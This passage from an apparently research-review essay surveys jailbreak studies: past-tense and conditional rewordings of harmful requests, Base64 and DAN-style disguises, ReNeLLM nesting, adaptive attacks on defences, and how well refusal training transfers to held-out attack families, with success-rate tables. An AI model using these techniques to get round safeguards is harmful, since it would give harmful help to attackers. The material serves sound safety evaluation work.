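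The lesson was narrow, however. Claude also refused a harmless control request when it came in the same role-play prompts, as the toy model does when it puts too much weight on the cue. Other tactics still worked on Claude, and at least one of the attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Combinations of tactics were especially effective. One that combined Base64 with two devices based on competing objectives succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% to Claude, and a more elaborate version reached 94% and 81%. Covering combinations is a much larger job than covering single tactics, since ten tactics can form 120 sets of three.

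### What happens inside the model

Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because GPT-4 and Claude were proprietary. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small models on an artificial language they generated. Each prompt combined tasks with objects, much as "design a bicycle" does. Whether a prompt was unsafe depended on the combination, just as it is fine to design a bicycle or recount the history of bombs, but not to design a bomb. The researchers then taught the models to give an empty response to unsafe combinations, using SFT, DPO or unlearning, a method that also lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

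They built artificial jailbreaks to match both causes proposed by Wei and colleagues. For mismatched generalisation, they gave some tasks a second name, like a word in another language, and kept that name out of the safety data. For competing objectives, they wrote prompts that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one.

Safety fine-tuning changed the models' weights only slightly. The change had a strong effect on how the models processed unsafe prompts and almost none on how they processed safe ones, so the internal activity for the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters. Successful jailbreaks produced activity much nearer the safe cluster, and the weight change hardly affected it. The models therefore processed these jailbreaks much like safe prompts. The most successful types of attack produced activity closest to that of safe prompts.

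Jain and colleagues also enlarged the weight change beyond its size after training. This made a model trained with SFT more robust to jailbreaks, and the model still performed well on safe prompts. The result is better evidence than the clusters alone, because it shows that the weight change causes refusals.

The researchers found similar clusters for safe and unsafe prompts in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but most of their evidence about jailbreaks comes from the artificial language. They also examined only successful jailbreaks. These are, by definition, prompts that the model failed to treat as unsafe, so some resemblance to safe prompts is to be expected.

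### Filling a gap: the past-tense study

A more direct way to test whether missing data cause a weakness is to add the data and see whether the weakness goes away. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) did this in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* with one of the simplest known jailbreaks, which rewrites a request for instructions on doing something as a question about how people did it in the past.

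"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each one in the past tense up to 20 times. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4, acting as the judge, found a harmful answer to any of the 20 versions. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88%. A single rewording already worked 57% of the time, so much of the increase came from the change of tense rather than from repeated attempts. Two other judges gave lower 20-attempt rates of 65% and 73%. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0% to 53%, and for Llama-3 8B, which had a system prompt urging caution, from 0% to 27%.

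Two comparisons suggest that training on known attacks had not covered the past-tense attack. Optimised strings developed against another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, according to the Llama-3 judge. By the same judge, the past-tense attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. R2D2 was trained specifically against optimised strings, yet the past-tense attack succeeded on 98% of requests to it, according to the GPT-4 judge.

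Rewording requests in the future tense was less effective than using the past tense, succeeding on 61% of requests with GPT-4o and only 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The second explanation is plausible, since a historian could ask the same questions about the past. The past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, but many of the answers were generic and less useful to an attacker.

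For the intervention, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They tested the fine-tuned model on past-tense rewordings of the other 50 requests. To limit over-refusal, they also mixed in varying numbers of ordinary conversations. The conversation counts below are calculated from the proportions they report.

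| Share of refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, and the effect carried over to requests not in the fine-tuning data. The increase in over-refusal depended on the number of ordinary conversations in the data. With about 19,300, the attack success rate fell by 50 points and over-refusal rose by only three. With 7,500, the attack stopped working, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts, which the researchers had chosen to resemble harmful ones.

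The experiment didn't include a comparison model fine-tuned on the same number of refusals of present-tense requests, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from covering the past tense and how much from training on more refusals. General caution probably contributed to the improvement in the runs with the most over-refusal. It is a less likely explanation for the 2% mix, where over-refusal barely changed.

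### Retests and a wider pattern

The past-tense attack has since become a standard test of unfamiliar prompts. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025), for example, uses it as one of five attacks that differ from a model's training data. It also still worked on the leading models of late 2025. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade firearms, and put each one in several tenses, in English and Hausa. For the English versions, ASR was as follows:

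| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 85% | 43% |

In Hausa, past-tense requests had an attack success rate of 78% to 85%. These rates are not comparable with those from 2024, because the models often answered even the present-tense requests and some of the topics, such as cheating in exams, are milder than the usual test material. However, all three models were most vulnerable in the past tense and least vulnerable in the future tense, which fits the suggestion that models treat questions about history as less harmful.

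Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that the weakness to changes in tense is one case of a broader weakness to changes in grammatical form. They rewrote the 100 JailbreakBench requests, which are all commands, in seven other forms, including statements, passives and conditionals, and tested 16 open models with ten attempts per request. The conditional was the most successful form in every model. Its attack success rate was higher than that of commands by 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B, the smallest gap, and by 71 in Apertus 8B, the largest.

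Commands also dominate fine-tuning data. In the data for Olmo 3, 81% to 87% of English user prompts end in a command rather than a question, depending on the training stage. Audits of topics and tactics would miss this imbalance, because a conditional sentence is neither a topic nor a tactic.

To test whether grammar affects refusal directly, Klerings and colleagues searched a small model, Gemma-2 2B, for internal features that respond to commands and feed the model's refusal signal. They found one and turned it up while the model processed harmful requests not phrased as commands. The model then refused every request it had previously answered, whereas turning up randomly chosen features changed only 18% of cases. Turning the feature down on harmful commands ended 23% of the refusals, but only 8% of the commands then got a harmful answer. In the toy model's terms, Gemma's rule lies somewhere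 between "content only" and "both needed".

A simple classifier, fitted to several models' internal activity on commands, could tell harmful from harmless requests about 70% of the time and did about as well on the other forms, so the models had not simply failed to detect the harm. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks resemble safe prompts in a model's internal activity. The difference may arise because they studied only successful attacks, or because they used an artificial language. At 70% accuracy, many individual harmful requests could also still be classified as harmless.

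Klerings and colleagues then ran a training experiment that made the comparison missing from the past-tense study. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B three times on a sample of the Tulu 3 data. The first training mix had no safety examples, the second had harmful requests phrased only as commands, and the third had paraphrases of those requests in varied forms. Safety examples made up about 1% of the second and third mixes.

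| Form of the harmful request | ASR, no safety data | ASR, commands only | ASR, varied forms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised (verbs turned into nouns) | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
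| Question, passive | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety data made up only of commands still reduced past-tense ASR from 86% to 58%, but barely affected conditionals. Safety data with varied grammatical forms reduced the average ASR across the eight rows from 41% to about 12%, while scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed much the same. This is stronger evidence for coverage than the past-tense study, because both models were trained to refuse and the main difference was the grammar of the requests in their training data.

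Varying the grammar of the harmful requests also made the model more vulnerable to commands, the most familiar form of request, on which ASR rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the model had fewer harmful commands to learn from, while the rest of its training data still consisted mostly of commands it was supposed to obey. They do not present balanced grammar as a general solution, since every dataset has some bias and nobody has a complete list of the cues a model might associate with refusal.

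## How do studies measure transfer to unseen attacks?

Klerings and colleagues measured transfer by training a model to refuse harmful commands and then testing it on questions and conditionals. Jailbreak researchers similarly train on some attacks, hold others back and compare success rates. An "unseen" attack can be anything from a new prompt written by a familiar method to a kind of attack invented after the model was trained.

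### Six ways to hold attacks back

The weakest design tests a model on new prompts from an attack already in its training data. A good result shows that the model has learned more than the exact training prompts, but not that it can resist other attacks. The new prompts may also closely resemble the training prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that the prompts in one public attack set all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the optimised string attached to it. A detector could do well on such a set by recognising that request, so the study built a replacement with 850 distinct requests.

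A slightly harder test uses new variants of a known attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) adapted several filters to six attack strategies and tested them on both the original attacks and altered versions. For example, the encoded attacks used for training were in ASCII codes or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, while the altered versions were in Morse code. The training set and the two test sets each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so the filters could not rely on having seen the requests before. The best filter was a guard model fine-tuned on machine-written imitations of one example per strategy. It reduced attack success by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants. The guard had evidently learned something broader than a particular cipher, but this test can't show whether training on ciphers would help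 it recognise role-play.

To test whether a defence transfers to unseen kinds of attack, researchers hold out a whole family of attacks from training. They often leave out each family in turn, retraining every time. A good result is evidence of transfer between mechanisms if the families really differ. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this design to test a detector of prompts that try to extract an application's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from four held-out families, with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, so the detector may have learned to recognise that goal, or some easy difference between the attacks and the harmless prompts. Held-out families can be much harder to detect. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks,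 two standard classifiers detected practically every known attack but only 76% and 40% of attacks from held-out families.

A model may also resist an unfamiliar disguise because it recognises the topic. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ruled out that explanation with Egida by holding out both topics and families of disguises. If a model does badly on such a test, however, either the topic or the disguise could be responsible. Testing new topics with old disguises, and old topics with new disguises, would separate the two effects.

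In a split by date, researchers train on attacks known before a certain day and test on later ones. This is close to a developer's real situation, and researchers don't have to decide which attack families count as new. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later. That decline is mild, but the test probably understates the problem. The researchers simulated part of the traffic by sampling each day's jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website, so a popular prompt could appear both before and after the split. The miss rate for new jailbreaks alone may have been much higher.

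Publication dates also can't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the test material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a developer may have private access to material before it is published. Once researchers release the data from a test period, later models can also train on it.

In the strictest design, researchers start from a base model and control all of its safety data, which they deliberately restrict. They then know which attacks the fine-tuning data lacked, although the pretraining text may still have contained some. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used this design for monitoring models in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. The drawback is that a model trained on such limited data may generalise differently from a commercial one.

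### The train-by-test matrix

A train-by-test matrix has a row for each training set and a column for each family of test attacks. The attack success rates in this one are invented:

| Family added to training | Role-play | Encoding | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Role-play | 10% | 45% | 25% |
| Encoding | 50% | 5% | 38% |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 48% | 10% |

The diagonal from 10% to 5% to 10% gives the results on trained families, and the other cells below the first row give the results on held-out ones. A simple transfer ratio compares the two. If $A$ is the family in training and $B$ the one held out, the ratio is:

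$$
T_{A\to B} = \frac{\text{ASR}_B^{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_B^{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_A^{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_A^{\text{after}}}
$$

A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a ratio of 1 means that the attack success rate fell by as many percentage points on the held-out family as on the trained one. A negative ratio means that training made the held-out attacks more successful.

In the invented example, training on role-play reduces the success rate of role-play attacks by 50 points, encoding attacks by 5 and multi-turn attacks by 15. This gives ratios of 0.1 for encoding and 0.3 for multi-turn attacks. Transfer can differ between the two directions. Training on multi-turn attacks reduces the success rates of both multi-turn and role-play attacks by 30 points, a ratio of 1.0. However, a high ratio doesn't make a model safe, since role-play attacks still succeed 30% of the time after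 this training.

The ratio also applies to the grammar experiment by Klerings and colleagues, with grammatical forms in place of attack families. Safety data made up only of commands reduced ASR by 38 points on commands, 28 on past-tense questions and 5 on conditionals. The ratio is 0.74 for past-tense questions and 0.13 for conditionals, a large difference that a single average would have hidden.

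The "before" figures should come from a suitable comparison model. Suppose that, in the invented example, training on the same number of refusals of plain harmful requests would have reduced multi-turn success from 40% to 30%. Then only five of the 15 points gained from role-play training are due to the role-play itself. The ratio also ignores over-refusal, which can look like transfer. Many studies don't report enough to check for this. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 jailbreak studies they surveyed used ASR as their only measure.

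### Overlap and earlier training

Training data often includes test prompts. More than a third of the 2,949 requests in Egida come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three public collections that researchers also use for testing. A model trained on all of Egida and then tested on HarmBench will therefore see some of the same requests in both. The collections also overlap with one another. *PatchBench* (2026) pooled 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak sets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates, malformed items and prompts that were unusable for its purpose.

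Filters for exact or nearly identical wording catch direct copies but can miss paraphrases and translations, which have to be found by comparing meaning. Feng and colleagues instead used a language model to check samples of their training data for the property that defined each held-out failure. The model usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

Related attack variants can also appear in both the training and test sets, even when they share no text. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept all seven variants from one attack generator in their test set, but put two variants from another, ReNeLLM, in the training set and a third in the test set. Success on that third variant is weaker evidence of transfer to a new attack family than success on the seven held-out variants.

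Researchers usually don't know what an off-the-shelf model's earlier safety training covered. They can exclude role-play attacks from their own data, but the developer may have trained the model on thousands of them. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of web attacks, makes the same point about pretrained models whose providers don't fully document the data. When the earlier training is unknown, holding out an attack family shows only the effect of the researchers' own training.

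A large gap between a model's scores on public and new prompts can be a sign of contamination (test prompts appearing in the training data), but it isn't proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts.

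The two sets also differ in other ways. Nearly half of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a guard that lets too much through would lose more accuracy on the new set. Many of the new prompts also presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which may be harder to detect. The results are a good reason to distrust scores on public prompts, but they don't show how much of the fall came from contamination.

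### Attempts, judges and noise

Allowing more attempts per request can raise an attack's score more than switching to a different attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier comparison in which one attack scored 89% against Llama 2 and another scored 31%. The first score was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%.

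Simply repeating a request can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, sampled 50 answers to each with high randomness, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for its most successful jailbreak on the same model, with about as many tries but a different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for advice on using adult dating apps, so both figures exaggerate the danger.

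The number of tries an attacker gets can also hide transfer. Suppose training reduces the chance of success per try from 10% to 1%. With one try, ASR falls by nine points. With 392 tries, it falls only from almost 100% to 98%. The same improvement can look large in relative terms or negligible, depending on the number of tries, so researchers need to keep that number the same before and after training and for both families.

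Unequal budgets also complicate comparisons between attack families. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences with an evolutionary search, which mutates and selects prompts, and with attacks driven by a language model. Against a guard model, the search succeeded in 3% of cases and the language-model attacks in 19%. Against a defence that adds a reminder to refuse, the search succeeded in 75% and the language-model attacks in 7%. The search had a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, compared with 24 for the language-model attacks. The extra tries may explain why the search was effective against the reminder, but they can't explain why it did worse than the language-model attacks against the guard.

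Judges make mistakes, and their error rates can vary between models and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect as follows:

$$
\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. It flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, which gives an ASR of 60%. It flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, which gives an ASR of 46%. The models appear to differ by 14 points although they are equally safe.

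Under this formula, if the judge's error rates stay the same during training, the measured fall in ASR equals the true fall multiplied by TPR − FPR. This factor cancels out of the transfer ratio if it is the same for both families. If it is 0.6 for the trained family and 0.3 for the held-out one, the measured ratio is half the true one. Training may also change the judge's error rates by changing the style of the model's answers.

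Those error rates can be high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with human labels on answers to HarmBench requests and found that the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most ordinary refusals, the easy cases. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of those 6,642 answers harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. On randomly chosen answers to Egida's requests, Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges, agreed with people about 78% of the time.

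The more attempts an attack makes, the more chances a judge has to count a failed attempt as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after a correction for these false alarms. Using several judges doesn't reliably fix this, because the four judges in the paper sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

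Sampling noise affects small tests most. Suppose each rate in the invented matrix came from 100 requests. If the two tests were independent, the five-point fall in the encoding rate after role-play training would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The ratio of 0.1 could then range from about −0.2 to 0.4. Using the same requests in both tests usually narrows the margin, while differences between training runs widen it. Generating many jailbreaks from a few requests adds less information than using the same number of different requests.

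### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All six designs can use fixed attacks, written before the researchers trained the defence. A real attacker can study the finished model, see what fails and try something else. In adaptive testing, researchers imitate this by revising the attack to suit the defence they are testing.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. They chose a strong attack for each defence and gave it a large computing budget. They also checked the successes by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain the high rates. These rates describe what a determined attacker can achieve, and an ordinary user would succeed much less often.

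*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) found a smaller but substantial effect for indirect prompt injection. For each defence, the study recorded the success rates of the best fixed and best adaptive attacks. On a small Qwen3 model, the average rate across defences rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the increase may come from case selection, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

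Adaptive testing can also change which model looks safest. In *GuardVal* (2025), most models withstood the first round of attacks, but after further rounds the models ranked differently for safety than they did on fixed benchmarks.

A held-out family of fixed attacks is still useful for comparing two training sets, because both models can be tested on the same attacks. It measures how well training generalises to attacks that nobody designed against the model. But an adaptive attacker looks for any remaining weakness, which may be in a family the training data covered, so good transfer to one unseen family is weak evidence of security.

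### The main test sets

HarmBench (2024) provides a test set of 400 harmful requests and standard procedures for comparing automated attacks. A specialised classifier marks whether each answer shows a successful attack. Many researchers still use these requests, as Nasr and colleagues did for jailbreaks, but contamination is likely because the requests are old and appear in datasets such as Egida. The classifier was one of the four judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

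JailbreakBench (2024) contains 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones, and a public store of attacks. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that the stored results came from five attack methods against four older models, the newest being GPT-4. Replaying those attacks today gives little evidence about robustness to unseen ones. The requests are still useful for building new attacks, as in the studies of tense and grammar.

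The StrongREJECT benchmark (2024) is best known for its scoring. It rates how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused, because a model can avoid refusing and still give a vague or useless answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge to make an initial selection of answers, but people rejected most of the ones it had flagged. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which studies a defence for reasoning models, used an attack model to turn StrongREJECT's requests into new jailbreaks.

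*Self-ReSET* also used 250 prompts from the WildJailbreak evaluation set as a test of unfamiliar attacks. For a model trained on WildJailbreak's training prompts, however, this is closer to a test of new prompts from known attacks.

A newer benchmark keeps its attacks secret. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, argue that developers can train against public prompts and tune models to public judges, which raises scores without improving robustness. They applied undisclosed versions of known attack techniques to 264 requests and tested eight open models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Because the techniques are public, the benchmark doesn't test entirely new families of attacks.

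Three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including genuine robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, and refusal of anything that looks like a jailbreak. Testing the models on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks would help to identify the last of these.

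### A checklist for claims about unseen attacks

- What exactly was new: the prompts, the variant, the family, the topic or the date? Do related attacks appear in training?
- Did the researchers control all the safety training, or start from a model with an unknown history?
- How did they look for overlap, including paraphrases and translations?
- Did a comparison model receive the same number of ordinary refusals?
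- Are success rates given for each family before and after training, with equal numbers of attempts?
- Did people check the judge on answers from these models and attacks, including answers it had passed as safe?
- How many distinct requests did the test use, and how large is the margin of error?
- How often does the model refuse harmless prompts, especially ones that resemble jailbreaks?
- Did anyone adapt an attack to the finished model?

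## Does variety of attacks matter more than the number of examples?

A developer adding 10,000 safety examples could include more examples of the attacks already in the data or some examples of each missing attack. Studies of this choice seem to disagree. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* and Wu and colleagues found large benefits from variety. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that quantity mattered more, and Feng and colleagues found that variety helped with some unfamiliar failures but did little for others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study varied and how much safety training its models already had.

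### Plain requests, jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested the four types of prompt in WildJailbreak by leaving some of them out. The researchers used SFT to train Llama 2 7B, a base model, on about 300,000 general examples from which they had removed refusals. They then added up to 200,000 safety examples, 50,000 of each type. They tested the resulting models on plain requests from HarmBench, on new jailbreaks made by WildJailbreak's own method, and on 300 prompts built from DAN ("Do Anything Now") templates, which tell the model to play a character with no rules. A further test used harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. All figures are percentages:

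| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests | ASR, WildJailbreak test | ASR, DAN | Refusal of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks, harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreaks, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
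| Both forms, harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

A model trained only on plain data refused almost every plain request, but jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak test still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Training on all four types of data reduced that rate to 1.7%. This gap exaggerates the benefit against unfamiliar attacks, because the test uses tactics that also appear in the training data. On DAN, a more independent test, the rate fell from 43.7% to 14.0%.

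Surprisingly, training on harmless prompts written in the form of jailbreaks, all with helpful answers, made the model better at refusing DAN prompts. When a model was trained only on harmful jailbreaks, attacks in WildJailbreak's test succeeded just 1.0% of the time, but DAN prompts succeeded 44.3% of the time. Adding the harmless prompts lowered the DAN rate to 16.0%.

The toy model of refusal suggests an explanation. If every training prompt that looks like a WildJailbreak jailbreak is harmful, a model can learn to refuse prompts based on their form. It will then refuse harmless prompts with the same form, as this one did 54.8% of the time, and miss harmful prompts with a different form, such as DAN. Once half of the jailbreak-like prompts are harmless, form no longer predicts harm, and the model has to rely on content to decide what to refuse. The researchers didn't test this explanation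 directly, but it accounts for both the over-refusal and the poor result on DAN.

Extra training data is a less likely explanation, even though adding the harmless prompts made the dataset larger. A separate run used half as much general data and 50,000 jailbreak-like examples, split evenly between harmful and harmless. It lowered the DAN rate to 9.0%, far below the 44.3% from harmful jailbreaks alone.

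Training on plain prompts worked better against simpler disguises. Without safety data, the model refused 60.0% of prompts on Jailbreak Trigger, a set of simple templated jailbreaks. It refused 79.8% after training on plain prompts, 80.0% after training on jailbreak-like ones, and 86.8% after training on all four types. Including jailbreak-like prompts in training therefore mattered most when the disguise was elaborate.

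### What training on DAN taught the model

The study also trained a model on existing public safety data, which combined HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and DAN prompts. Its rate on DAN was 27.3%, but it had been trained on DAN prompts. On WildJailbreak's test, its rate was 67.7%, only slightly better than the 71.0% without any safety data.

Separate runs confirm that the DAN prompts were responsible. Training on them alone gave the same 27.3% success rate for DAN attacks, while HH-RLHF alone gave 68.0% and Safe-RLHF alone 69.3%, both slightly worse than no safety data. Training on DAN prompts reduced attack success by 38.7 points on DAN but only 2.7 points on WildJailbreak's test, which gives a transfer ratio, as used in the previous section, of 0.07. Training on all of WildJailbreak reduced success by 69.3 points on its own test and 52.0 points on DAN, a ratio of 0.75.

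These ratios compare whole datasets, which differ in size and answer quality as well as in their attacks. DAN may also resemble the attacks in WildJailbreak more than it seems to, since WildJailbreak's tactics came from chat logs in which some users had probably pasted DAN prompts. Even so, the large gap between the ratios is hard to explain without the difference in attacks.

### Two thousand mixed examples or sixty thousand plain ones

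Leaving out a type of prompt changes both the variety and the size of a dataset. To separate the two, the researchers ran another series with 150,000 general examples and equal numbers of safety examples from different mixes. "Jailbreak form" in this table includes both harmful and harmless prompts, and all figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Safety examples | DAN: plain only | DAN: jailbreak form only | DAN: all four types | WildJailbreak test: plain only | WildJailbreak test: jailbreak form only | WildJailbreak test: all four types |
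|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 57.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 64.0 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 53.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 30,000 | 50.3 | 18.0 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 60,000 | 46.3 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Without safety data, the rates were 74.7% on DAN and 72.5% on WildJailbreak's test.

Training on 2,000 mixed examples worked better against both kinds of jailbreak than training on 60,000 plain ones. On WildJailbreak's test, increasing the plain data from 2,000 to 60,000 examples reduced the attack success rate by seven points, from 64.0% to 57.0%. Replacing the 2,000 plain examples with 2,000 mixed ones reduced it by more than 54 points.

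More examples still helped once the data included jailbreaks. Going from 2,000 to 60,000 mixed examples cut the DAN rate from 33.7% to 14.3%. The largest sets of jailbreak-like prompts did slightly better on DAN, but plain harmful requests succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the mixed set of the same size. A model can evidently learn to refuse disguised harmful requests without learning to refuse all the plain ones.

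This is strong evidence that a missing type of prompt matters. It is weaker evidence about the number of tactics, because the experiment never compared a few tactics with many. Even the smallest mixed set had varied tactics. Its roughly 500 harmful jailbreaks each combined two to seven randomly chosen tactics, for a total of between 1,000 and 3,500 uses. We can't tell from these runs whether 500 jailbreaks that all used the same three tactics would have worked as well.

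### Varying wording, topics and tactics separately

Wu and colleagues came closer to that comparison with their TRIDENT datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which had no prior safety training, on 3,000 harmful prompts from each of seven datasets, so dataset size could not explain the results. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. This strict threshold makes the success rates look low beside those of other studies.

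TRIDENT-Edge, which disguises its prompts by six methods, generally did best. Its advantage was largest on three of the seven tests, for which Wu and colleagues used attack methods that TRIDENT-Edge also contains. Averaged over these three, attacks succeeded 10% of the time after training on TRIDENT-Edge, 14% after WildJailbreak, and about 20% after AART and AttaQ, two older datasets that contain little deliberate disguise. On the other four tests, the averages were all between 5% and 8%, and AttaQ had the lowest rate on HarmBench, at 1%.

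The researchers then varied wording, topic and tactics one at a time. To reduce the variety of wording, they either had a model rewrite the prompts of TRIDENT-Core, their undisguised dataset, in simpler vocabulary, or selected prompts that resembled one another. They compared these sets with ordinary samples of the same size, 3,000 examples. Averaged over seven tests, attacks succeeded 27% of the time on the untreated model, 19% after training on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after training on the ordinary sample. Prompts that resemble one another probably also share topics, so the selected set may have lost more than variety of wording. But the rewritten set kept the original intents and did just as badly, so wording itself is a more convincing explanation.

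A model trained on two of TRIDENT's 14 domains of harm did somewhat better on those two than a model trained on all 14, but worse on the others. A fixed number of examples forces this trade-off, since each example from a new domain leaves one fewer for the old ones.

The experiment on tactics used the same underlying requests three times. One version disguised them all as questions about the past, another used ReNeLLM, a method that rewords a request and nests it inside another task, and the third was the mixed set with six methods. The ASRs, in per cent, were:

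| Test | Untreated | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 19 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| XSTest in the past tense | 41 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| AdvBench with persona modulation | 44 | 49 | 36 | 9 |
| StrongREJECT | 25 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| DAN | 49 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| JailbreakV | 45 | 28 | 24 | 19 |

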